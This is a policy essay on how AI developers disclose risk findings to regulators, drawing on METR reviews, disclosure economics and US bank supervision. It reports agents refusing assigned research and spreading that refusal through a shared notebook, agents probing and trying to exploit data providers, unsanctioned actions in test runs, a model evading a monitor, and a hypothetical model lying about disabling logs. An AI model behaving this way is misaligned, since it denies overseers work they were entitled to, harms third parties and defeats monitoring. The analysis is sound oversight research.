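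Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still judged the risk to be low, but based this less on the monitoring and more on the models' limited capabilities. Good monitoring could keep the risk low as models improve, but an argument from limited capabilities weakens with each more capable model. The missing examples therefore matter more for future models than for the ones the report covered.

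Anthropic may have had a sound reason to remove the examples, since describing how a model evaded a monitor could help someone repeat it. It could still have added a sentence saying that the omitted examples reflected badly on its monitoring. It did let METR say so in its review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions during publication. The review does not establish whether any government received the internal version. If officials had only the public version, they too would have overestimated the monitoring.

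Other redactions seem to have mattered less. METR received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For its pilot study of internal models at four companies, METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. This helps readers who cannot see the cuts, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

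In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. It had no veto over publishing their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, though it kept a right to redact. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had spent more than eleven weeks inside the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

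This reason passes the reversal test fairly well, because a competitor could use the redacted details whether they were reassuring or alarming. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that they included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot tell whether METR weighed it correctly. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

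METR also has possible conflicts of interest. It took no payment for the work, but notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, draws on her experience of METR's investigations to argue that developers should publish evidence about risk, because a trusted verdict is not enough. She thinks most company statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. Publishing the evidence would let outside scientists form their own views, let competitors copy safety methods that work, and help people tell competent evaluators from friendly ones. She accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property and that outsiders will have to trust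 evaluators not to lie. Her argument also applies to governments. If a developer gives an agency all its evidence in confidence, the agency may make a better decision, but outside scientists cannot check whether it did.

### Near misses and the dark figure

Companies sometimes voluntarily disclose failures that harmed nobody. Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Risk Report*, published under his blog's name, thezvi, covers several from Anthropic's August report, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and a group of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe another, in which an agent in an experiment refused to invent new misalignment techniques and recorded its reluctance in a shared notebook. Later agents read the notebook and refused too. The experiment's metrics looked normal, and nobody noticed for three days.

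These disclosures are evidence that Anthropic publishes bad news as well as good. But the company decides which failures to describe, and readers cannot compare them with those it leaves out.

Criminologists call the crimes that never reach official records the "dark figure", and Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the term to AI agents that break rules. Their study covers 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026. It includes only incidents that somebody observed and then disclosed, so it leaves out those that companies missed and those they kept quiet about. There are signs that companies missed many. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of the samples in the training runs behind two of the reported cases. If the monitored samples were chosen at random, the monitors had about a four-in-five chance of missing any single bad episode in such a run.

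The research organisation Transluce found earlier activity than any developer had reported by examining an independent dataset, the records of urlquery.net, a site that scans web addresses. The records contained traces of agents that had been sent to collect data and probed the data providers for weaknesses when normal retrieval failed. On three occasions between 25 May and 21 June, agents tried and failed to exploit a provider. Shared targets, tactics and timing link two of these attempts to OpenAI's agents. Transluce found the same pattern of escalation as early as 6 March, two months before OpenAI's chronology begins, and possible signs of it from November 2025.

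The earlier date shows that the public record was incomplete, but it doesn't show that anyone concealed anything. Transluce could see requests arriving at websites but not whether a developer's staff had noticed them, so the company could have missed the March activity. The data also don't show whether a developer had told a government privately. Lemieux and Abouzeid think that nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, although they leave the legal question open. If they are right, the state would have learned of most of these incidents only through a developer's voluntary disclosure or quarterly summary.

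Nobody can estimate the dark figure (the number of unrecorded incidents) from this evidence. To estimate how often agents misbehave, a researcher also needs to know how many runs went well, and only the UK AISI's report on its July tests gives that number. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs in those tests, or about 8 per cent. The rate could be very different with the usual safeguards in place.

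### Findings that nobody produced

A company can also lack a finding because it never looked. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of its classifiers, the programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse after discovering it. Until then, it could not have told a government about the gap.

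When a result is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer decided not to look for it or failed to notice it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities during METR's autumn assessment. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so the change did not suppress a result. It could have been a sensible way to save time or a way to avoid an awkward result. Outsiders know that the check is missing only because METR mentioned the plan.

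More disclosure could make this problem worse. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to publish information about governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of policy options include compulsory experiments, which would remove a company's choice about whether to look. Such a rule would have to specify how much testing to do. If the hypothetical model misbehaves in 8 per cent of runs, a developer that tests it ten times instead of fifty has a 43 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. In that case, it could truthfully tell any government that its tests had found no deception.

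## Why would a developer withhold a finding from a regulator who promises secrecy?

Economists have modelled withholding since around 1980, mostly using cases in which sellers hide faults from buyers or managers hide bad forecasts from investors. Their models also apply to confidential disclosure, because a developer may trust a regulator to keep a secret and still not want the regulator to think its AI model is dangerous.

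### Why silence should not work

In the simplest models, a company gains nothing by staying silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why using the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. His best choice is therefore to state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise found that buyers assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

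Suppose many developers report to one regulator. Each has a model whose risk lies between 0 (harmless) and 1 (extremely dangerous), with every level equally likely, and each wants to appear safe. If they all stayed silent, the regulator would assume that each model had the average risk, 0.5. Developers with a lower risk would gain by proving it. The average risk among those still silent would then be 0.75, so developers between 0.5 and 0.75 would speak too. That would raise the average to 0.875, and the process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only the developers with the most dangerous models had nothing to gain by speaking.

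The argument depends on strong assumptions. Grossman's seller knows the number of apples, the buyers know that he knows, and a true statement costs nothing to make or check. The hypothetical developer with four bad runs out of fifty doesn't know how dangerous its model is, and the regulator doesn't know that the developer ran the test.

### When the regulator cannot tell who has looked

Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers withhold forecasts that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. In his model (presented in Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*), investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who has no forecast.

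The same model shows how many developers would withhold a finding. Let q be the probability that a developer has tested its AI system and knows the risk, and let t be the level of risk the regulator attributes to a developer that says nothing. A developer that knows its risk discloses it only if it is below t.

The silent developers then fall into two groups. A share 1 − q of all developers never tested, and their average risk is 1/2. A share q(1 − t) tested and found a risk above t, and their average risk is (1 + t)/2. If the regulator reasons correctly, t equals the average across both groups:

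t = [(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)]

The denominator simplifies to 1 − qt and the numerator to (1 − qt²)/2. Multiplying out gives qt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

| Chance that a developer knows its risk (q) | Risk above which it stays silent (t) | Share of informed developers that withhold | Share of all developers that withhold a bad result |
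|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 41% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 24% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 9% | 9% |

When half of developers know their risk, 41 per cent of that half say nothing. The regulator treats each silent developer as having a risk of 0.59, but those hiding a result have an average risk of 0.79. They benefit from silence because the regulator cannot distinguish them from developers that never tested, whose average risk is lower.

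In the last column, the number of hidden bad results rises as q goes from 0.5 to 0.75, because more developers are informed, even though a smaller share of them withhold. The number falls only once testing is very common. A modest increase in testing could therefore raise the number of findings concealed from a regulator, although the developers themselves would know more.

Required testing works much better if the regulator can be sure that each developer has done it, because q then equals 1 and a missing result looks like a bad one. A rule that required fifty runs of the logging test would have this effect. California's duty to summarise "any assessment" does not, because Cal OES cannot tell a developer that made no assessment from one that withheld an assessment. A promise of secrecy does not help, since the developer is hiding the result from the regulator itself.

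### The incentive not to look

A law can instead require developers to report whatever they find. This stops those that have tested from withholding results, but it also makes testing less attractive. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that choose whether to pay for a test of their product. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If it has to publish both, the test is worth less to it, so fewer firms pay for one.

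The duty to disclose also makes a developer that never tests look safer. When disclosure is voluntary, people suspect that a silent developer is hiding something, but when it is mandatory and developers obey, people conclude that the developer hasn't tested and assume its risk is average. With the numbers above and q at 0.5, a developer that never tests appears to have a risk of 0.59 under voluntary disclosure and 0.5 under a duty.

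For a developer that cares only about how risky it appears, testing under voluntary disclosure lowers its apparent risk by an average of 0.17 (t²/2). Under a duty to report, the average gain is zero because good and bad results cancel out, and the developer still has to pay for the test. Polinsky and Shavell's firms keep some reason to test under a duty, because knowing the risk helps them set a price. An AI developer has a better reason, because it can fix a fault only after finding it. A reporting duty is therefore unlikely to stop testing altogether and more likely to affect optional tests, such as the last forty of the fifty runs.

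Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In their model, voluntary disclosure can be better because it leads to more testing, which gives buyers more good news. This advantage matters less for AI, where a regulator mostly needs the bad news. But the loss of testing would still be serious, because a developer that never discovers its model is deceptive can't report or fix the problem.

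They point out that if a government could perfectly regulate testing, a duty to disclose would do no harm, because firms could not avoid learning the results. Real rules require only some of the tests that matter. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, which would grow as models acquired abilities nobody had thought to list.

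In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same result under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they do not care what the firm discloses, and the firm wants to know the risk because it will pay for any harm. This works only if the firm can afford to pay, which may not be true in an AI catastrophe.

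### What secrecy can change

Secrecy does help when disclosure itself harms the developer. In the models of costly disclosure that Smith describes, everyone knows that the firm is informed, but disclosing hurts it, perhaps by giving competitors something useful. Suppose that every developer knows its risk and that disclosing it does the developer as much harm as appearing 0.1 riskier. Developers with a risk above 0.8, a fifth of the total, then stay silent. If secrecy halved that harm, only a tenth would.

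In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) applies this idea to frontier AI. In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the people who can defend against it. A public warning also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory may be ahead, so the competitor may speed up its own research. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they withhold more often. In an example with invented values, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding issue a warning, compared with 28 per cent of the others, and the competitor speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings.

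Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders but is hidden from the competitor. Reporting rises to 31 per cent among advanced laboratories and 33 per cent among the others, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as with public warnings alone. The competitor speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings. If it reacted more often, advanced laboratories would all report confidentially, and a public warning would no longer be a sign of progress worth chasing.

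This is a strong theoretical argument for confidential channels, but the recipients in Ding's model can only fix vulnerable software. They cannot delay a laboratory's next AI system or fine the laboratory. Even so, about two-thirds of the model's laboratories with a dangerous finding say nothing, because they would gain too little to justify checking and preparing a report.

### A reporting decision in figures

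A regulator does have such powers. Suppose that the hypothetical developer must decide whether to report its four bad runs to an agency that promises secrecy, that the law requires a report, and that the company considers only money. Its expected costs are:

Reporting = (chance of a leak × market loss) + (chance of intervention × cost of delay)

Silence = chance of discovery × (fine + reputational loss)

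In this invented example, a company that reports a finding faces a 5 per cent chance of a leak, which would cost it $500 million in market value, and a 40 per cent chance that the agency delays a product, which would cost it $100 million. The expected cost of reporting is therefore $25 million plus $40 million, or $65 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody discovers the finding, which would bring a $1 million fine (the most that SB 53 allows per violation) and $300 million in damage to its reputation. The expected cost of silence is $30.1 million, so the company withholds the finding.

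| Change to the figures | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $65m | $30.1m | Silence |
| No chance of a leak | $40m | $30.1m | Silence |
| No chance of a leak, 5% chance of discovery | $40m | $15.05m | Silence |
| 30% chance of discovery | $65m | $90.3m | Reporting |

Perfect secrecy would save the company $25 million, but the company still wouldn't report, because the other $40 million of the cost comes from what the agency itself might do with the finding. Officials could promise never to delay a product, but then they would have agreed not to act on the warnings they collect.

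The chance of discovery matters more. With the original leak risk, the company does better to report once that chance passes about 22 per cent. Perfect secrecy lowers that threshold to 13 per cent, but it can also make discovery less likely, because outsiders cannot notice that a confidential report is missing. In the third row of the table, this halves the chance of discovery, and the company has less reason to report than it did with perfect secrecy alone.

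A fine of this size adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence, so it hardly affects the decision. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $350 million for reporting to be cheaper. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is well above that.

### Lower penalties for those who report

Many authorities reduce the penalty for people who report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an offender will report if the reduced penalty is no greater than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the fine is $1 million and the chance is 10 per cent, the reduced penalty can be at most $100,000. At $100,000, people have as much reason to obey the law as before, because an offender expects to pay the same amount whether or not they report. The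 authority saves money because it does not have to investigate those who confess.

The reduction should be largest when the authority knows least. When OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, the victim's investigators already had the name of an OpenAI server, so by this reasoning the company needed little inducement to disclose. The hypothetical developer would need much more, because nobody outside it knows about the finding.

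Kaplow and Shavell observe that reductions in penalties for self-reporting are often too small to make reporting worthwhile. They also suggest that some offenders stay silent because they underestimate the penalty or the chance of being caught, do not realise they have broken a rule, or know that their violation would be unusually hard to detect. An AI developer could easily break a reporting rule without realising it, because the legal definition of reportable deception is so uncertain.

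Reduced penalties would do little for the developer in the worked example. Finding a deceptive model is not an offence, so there is no penalty to reduce. The developer's costs come from delay and lost market value, and waiving a $1 million fine would not offset them. A reduction could matter later if the company missed the deadline and then decided to report, because a late report would be an admission that it had broken the law.

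A government could also reward reports, and Ding counts safe harbours among such rewards. But in Ding's model, rewards can backfire when the only channel is public. If the reward is large enough, more laboratories issue warnings, the competitor speeds up after every one, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could warn at all. Adding a confidential channel with the same reward avoids this problem in the model, because advanced laboratories can then collect the reward without alerting the competitor.

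### Where the models fit AI companies badly

Companies disclose bad news quite often, although most of these models assume that they want only to look good. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) finds that managers' earnings forecasts include a substantial number of negative surprises, which the classic models rule out. It explains them with disclosure costs that differ between firms and that only the firm itself knows. If AI developers are similar, a regulator cannot infer much from silence. The developer might have a bad result, no result, or a harmless result that it cannot describe without revealing a valuable training method.

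Even the best performers may stay silent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. The post is about disclosure to an audience whose preferences are uncertain, which fairly describes a developer's position with a new agency. One official might see the four bad runs as evidence of careful testing, while another might see them as a reason to cancel a contract.

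Developers also have mixed motives. A company that fears a catastrophe has a reason to warn others even if doing so harms its own interests. In Ding's model, if preventing a shared accident is the only benefit of a warning, laboratories warn only when doing so reduces the risk overall. Disclosing some dangers can also help a company's business. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", as Ding recounts. A model that can find such flaws is dangerous but also impressive. A model that lies about switching off its logs doesn't impress customers in the same way, so a developer might be slower to disclose that kind of finding.

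In the models, a company is also a single actor that knows what it has found. But the hypothetical developer's engineers disagree about what the four runs mean, and at OpenAI the leaders of the July response had never heard of the message board that colleagues had seen in May. In a paper on corporate crime, Angelucci and Han treat the firm and its employees as separate parties who can each report wrongdoing. They note that schemes for companies that report often protect the employees involved too, but that schemes for employees who report are rare and differ in how they treat the company.

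The more employees know about a finding, the more likely it is to be discovered. Suppose twenty people at the hypothetical developer know about the four runs, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider. Combined with the original 10 per cent chance of discovery by other means, the total chance is about 26 per cent. Silence then costs $79 million and reporting $65 million, so the company should report. Managers who see this might report, or they might limit how many people hear about the next finding.

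Most of the models cover a single encounter. Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to give the seller the strongest reason to hide things. A frontier developer, however, deals with the same few officials over every new model. If being caught hiding the four runs made a delay to each of its next five products certain, instead of 40 per cent likely, the cost of being caught would rise by $300 million. With the original 10 per cent chance of discovery, silence would cost $60.1 million, almost as much as reporting.

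But repeated dealings can also discourage a first report. Smith mentions models in which a firm that has information in one period is likely to have it in the next. If a developer reports a deception test this quarter, officials will know it runs such tests and will wonder about the result if next quarter's summary leaves the test out. The developer can avoid that question by never mentioning the test. The engineers' disagreement gives it a defensible reason to wait for more runs, and it may have a newer model to test by the time they agree.

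## What does confidential bank supervision show?

Banks in the United States have shown their books to government examiners in confidence since the 1860s, so banking has a far longer record than AI of what officials learn in private and what they do about it. Three federal agencies do most of the examining: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is the central bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. Bank examiners inspect banks themselves, unlike the regulator in the economic models of withholding, who waits for a company to decide what to disclose.

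### How examiners learn about a bank

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once a year, or every eighteen months for smaller, healthier ones. Examiners may read any of the bank's records and question its staff under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs them faces up to five years in prison. A large bank has a dedicated team of examiners that works on it all year. According to the Federal Reserve, these teams meet managers regularly, read the bank's internal risk reports and exchange information with other supervisors. They also take part in "horizontal" examinations, which review the same subject at several banks at once so that examiners can compare them.

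Examiners then rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six subjects: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and sensitivity to market risk. The initials give the system its name, CAMELS. Examiners also give the bank an overall rating, which they decide by judgement rather than by averaging the six ratings.

When examiners find a problem, they send the bank a written demand to fix it, called a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". If that fails, the agency can negotiate an informal agreement, called a memorandum of understanding, or issue a formal enforcement order. Of these measures, only formal orders are routinely made public.

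### Who may see what the examiners write

Ratings, examination reports and letters between a bank and its supervisors are confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) defines the term, in general, as supervisory records and correspondence that the bank examination privilege protects. The agency controls this information even when the bank holds a copy, so a bank may not advertise a good rating or warn its investors about a bad one. The FDIC's current rule generally requires a bank to get approval before sharing it, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). However, an examiner who reads records that a bank made for its own business does not normally gain a right to keep the facts in them secret.

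The bank examination privilege belongs to the supervising agency and lets it keep its examiners' opinions and recommendations out of lawsuits. Courts created the privilege so that bankers and examiners could speak frankly. It does not cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it if a litigant's need is strong enough.

Another rule protects the bank's own privilege. Since 2006, a federal statute has let anyone who gives information to a banking agency during supervision keep any privilege over it against everyone else. If a similar rule had covered prosecutors, Marc Toberoff could have given them his files without losing the privilege against D.C. Comics. But the statute protects only disclosures to recipients Congress has named. It did not mention the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau when the bureau opened in July 2011, and banks' lawyers worried about giving the bureau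 privileged documents until Congress added it in December 2012. A developer that sent its lawyers' memo to Cal OES today would have the same worry.

The penalties for leaks can be heavy. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs employee who had been an examiner at the New York Fed obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty to theft of government property, and Goldman later paid $50 million to New York's banking regulator and $36.3 million to the Fed. Goldman was punished for using confidential information about other banks, and AI developers most fear this kind of leak, in which a competitor gets their secrets.

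The FDIC and OCC have proposed loosening some of these rules. The FDIC's June 2026 proposal would be its first major update in roughly three decades, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026), and the OCC followed in August. Banks could generally share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners without seeking approval each time (Simpson Thacher). The OCC would also end heightened confidentiality after 25 years (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Only the OCC would delete the warning that it may refer leaks for criminal prosecution (Morrison Foerster, *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*), though the underlying criminal statutes would remain in force.

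None of these proposals would let depositors see a bank's rating. They would mostly help banks do business, and they are based on the view that secrecy hinders banks as well as protecting them.

Officials can also lose secrets by accident. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had read its emails, including some about the condition of banks. The three agencies promised in July 2026 to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a material breach of its supervisory information. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that this promise is unenforceable, while a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours.

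### Suspicious activity reports

Banks also send the government millions of confidential reports about their customers. If a bank suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or another crime, it must generally file a suspicious activity report within 30 days with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. An official or banker who unlawfully discloses a report can go to prison for up to five years.

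In return, the bank gets a broad safe harbour. A customer cannot successfully sue it for filing, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. A federal appeals court in New York held in 1999 that the statute does not require it, while one in Atlanta had read the statute more narrowly in 1997.

These incentives all favour filing. A missed report can lead to a large penalty, whereas an unnecessary one takes a few hours of staff time and carries almost no legal risk, so banks file defensively. FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or roughly 12,600 a day. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, shows how higher fines can make reports less informative. A bank that fears punishment for every omission reports weaker and weaker suspicions, and investigators can no longer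 tell which ones it takes seriously. In the extreme case, a bank reports every transaction, which gives investigators no help in finding the suspicious ones.

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies tried to reduce the volume of filings. They clarified that a bank does not have to file just because a customer's cash transactions fall near the $10,000 level that triggers a separate report. They also clarified that a bank does not have to document every decision not to file.

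AI developers could also flood officials with reports if the reporting threshold were low. Under a duty to report anything suspicious, Anthropic would have had to send officials the 9.2 million transcripts that its search flagged in August 2026, or at least a long summary of them.

However, the number of filings is poor evidence that a safe harbour makes companies candid about themselves, because a bank that files a report is usually reporting somebody else's conduct. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer telling the police about a user who asked for help with a weapon. The hypothetical developer with four deceptive runs would be reporting on its own product, and immunity from a customer's lawsuit would not stop the regulator from delaying that product.

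Filing a report also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories based on more than 2,000 leaked reports. The reports described banks that had flagged suspicious clients and kept moving their money. The FinCEN official who leaked the reports received six months in prison.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

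The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 is a good test of confidential supervision because the Fed later published much of what it had known. SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. More than 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities and a plan to raise capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day and a further $100 billion on 10 March, when California's banking regulator closed the bank. The FDIC later estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

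The Federal Reserve published its review seven weeks after the failure. The bank had 31 open safety-and-soundness findings, about three times as many as its peers, and 12 were in the urgent category. The oldest dated from June 2019.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Liquidity management had basic weaknesses | Issued six findings but left the liquidity rating satisfactory |
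| May 2022 | The risk-management programme was "not effective" | Issued three urgent findings |
| July 2022 onwards | The bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests | Treated the shortfall as an operational matter |
| August 2022 | Weaknesses were widespread | Made the first downgrade since at least 2017 |
| October to November 2022 | Rising rates were going to reduce income, and the bank's interest-rate models were unreliable | Issued one finding and planned a downgrade |
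| February 2023 | SVB had "significant safety and soundness risks", in the words of a briefing to the Fed's Board | Continued to draft an enforcement agreement |

Supervisors spent more than seven months on that agreement, a memorandum of understanding. The last draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day the bank closed.

So the Fed had enough information, but it misjudged some of it. Of the 31 findings, six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest-rate risk, while at least a dozen concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, which matter but did not cause the bank to fail. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), one critic argued that supervision had drifted towards something like management consulting. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, made a similar point in a July 2026 speech on the Federal Reserve website, saying that "more findings do not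 equal better supervision".

The bank also improved its figures by changing the assumptions behind them. In April 2022 it was in breach of its internal limit on interest-rate risk, and it dealt with this by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. When it failed its liquidity tests, managers switched to less conservative assumptions. Examiners had a right of entry that gave them access to the bank's models, so they could see both changes, but they still had to notice that the results had improved because of the new assumptions.

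### Why they did not act sooner

The 2023 review blames a cautious, consensus-driven process. Staff at the San Francisco Fed had formal authority over ratings but in practice sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. SVB had recently received satisfactory ratings as a smaller bank, and its new supervisors wondered whether they could reasonably reverse them so soon. Many staff said that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 supervisors told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its technology, then dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not support it.

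A second inquiry, by the consulting firm Starling, reached a partly different conclusion. Bowman commissioned it and announced its initial findings in September 2026. Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026) reports that Starling found staff knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but were slow to act because of a long-standing culture of risk aversion. Starling rejected the idea that the looser rules introduced after 2018, or instructions from Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision until October 2021, had caused the delay.

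Neither account comes from a neutral party. Fed staff wrote the 2023 review in about six weeks, for a vice chair who wanted tougher rules. Bowman favours lighter supervision and has cut the Fed's supervision division by about 30 per cent, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called the new report an attempt to rewrite history. The Fed has not released the full text, so outsiders cannot check Starling's evidence against the 2023 interviews. But both inquiries found that supervisors had seen serious weaknesses and hesitated to act until they were sure.

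A confidential report on an AI model might not lead to action either. The hypothetical developer's engineers could not agree on what four bad runs out of fifty meant. An official reading their report would be at least as uncertain and have the same reason to ask for more evidence.

The Fed now requires examination teams to report monthly to senior officials on unresolved concerns. JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026) reports that the Fed has also been reviewing its open findings and aims to turn those it considers immaterial into non-binding observations. That should make the important findings easier to see, but it also lets officials shorten a long list without the bank fixing anything, and the public would not know.

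### What depositors could not see

SVB's customers could not see its supervisory ratings, the 31 findings or the draft agreement. Its published accounts disclosed the unrealised losses on its securities, but not that examiners considered its risk management ineffective. The Federal Reserve (2023) released the supervisory documents as an exception, and only after the bank had failed.

Secrecy also limited what the Fed could do. Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised his bank. After discussing a downgrade of SVB, senior officials considered removing him but decided not to. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that they wanted to avoid revealing supervisory information and signalling to the market that the bank was in decline.

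Publishing the ratings might not have saved SVB. Its customers ran within a day of hearing bad news from the bank itself, and they might have run just as fast after a published downgrade in August 2022. An earlier run might have cost the insurance fund less, because the bank would have had less time to deteriorate, or it might have destroyed a bank that could still have raised capital.

### What changed when enforcement orders became public

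A 1989 law provides better evidence about the effects of publicity. Until then, US regulators had generally kept their enforcement orders against banks private. After hundreds of savings-and-loan institutions (specialised mortgage lenders) failed in the 1980s, Congress required regulators to publish the orders. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compared orders from before and after the change. Once the orders were public, regulators issued more of them, intervened sooner and relied more on signals that the public could also observe. The orders also became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate.

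The same law also reorganised supervision and strengthened regulators' powers, and the savings-and-loan crisis around 1989 would have made regulators quicker to act anyway. Kleymenova and Tomy considered the crisis as an alternative explanation. Their most persuasive evidence is that regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties where more people read newspapers. A national change in regulators' powers or attitudes would not by itself produce that pattern, although these counties may differ in other ways.

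Publicity also affected the banks. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* summarises a 2020 draft of the study, in which banks that received an order under the public regime were 36 to 45 per cent more likely to fail than those that received one in secret. They failed 74 per cent faster, or nearly nine months earlier, as depositors withdrew their money. They also raised their capital ratios by 1 per cent relative to banks without an order.

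The extra failures were harmful if some of the banks were sound, because publicity then destroyed those banks needlessly. If the banks were already insolvent, closing them nine months earlier probably saved the insurance fund money. The figures don't show which of the banks were insolvent.

For AI, the change in regulators' behaviour matters more than the change in bank failures. SVB's supervisors delayed in private and faced no consequences for it until the bank collapsed. Kleymenova and Tomy's results suggest that officials act sooner when others can see whether they have acted. But officials who care about public opinion may also concentrate on what the public already knows. An AI agency that published its enforcement actions might respond quickly to something like the Hugging Face breach and still neglect an unpublicised finding in a quarterly summary.

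### Publishing stress-test results

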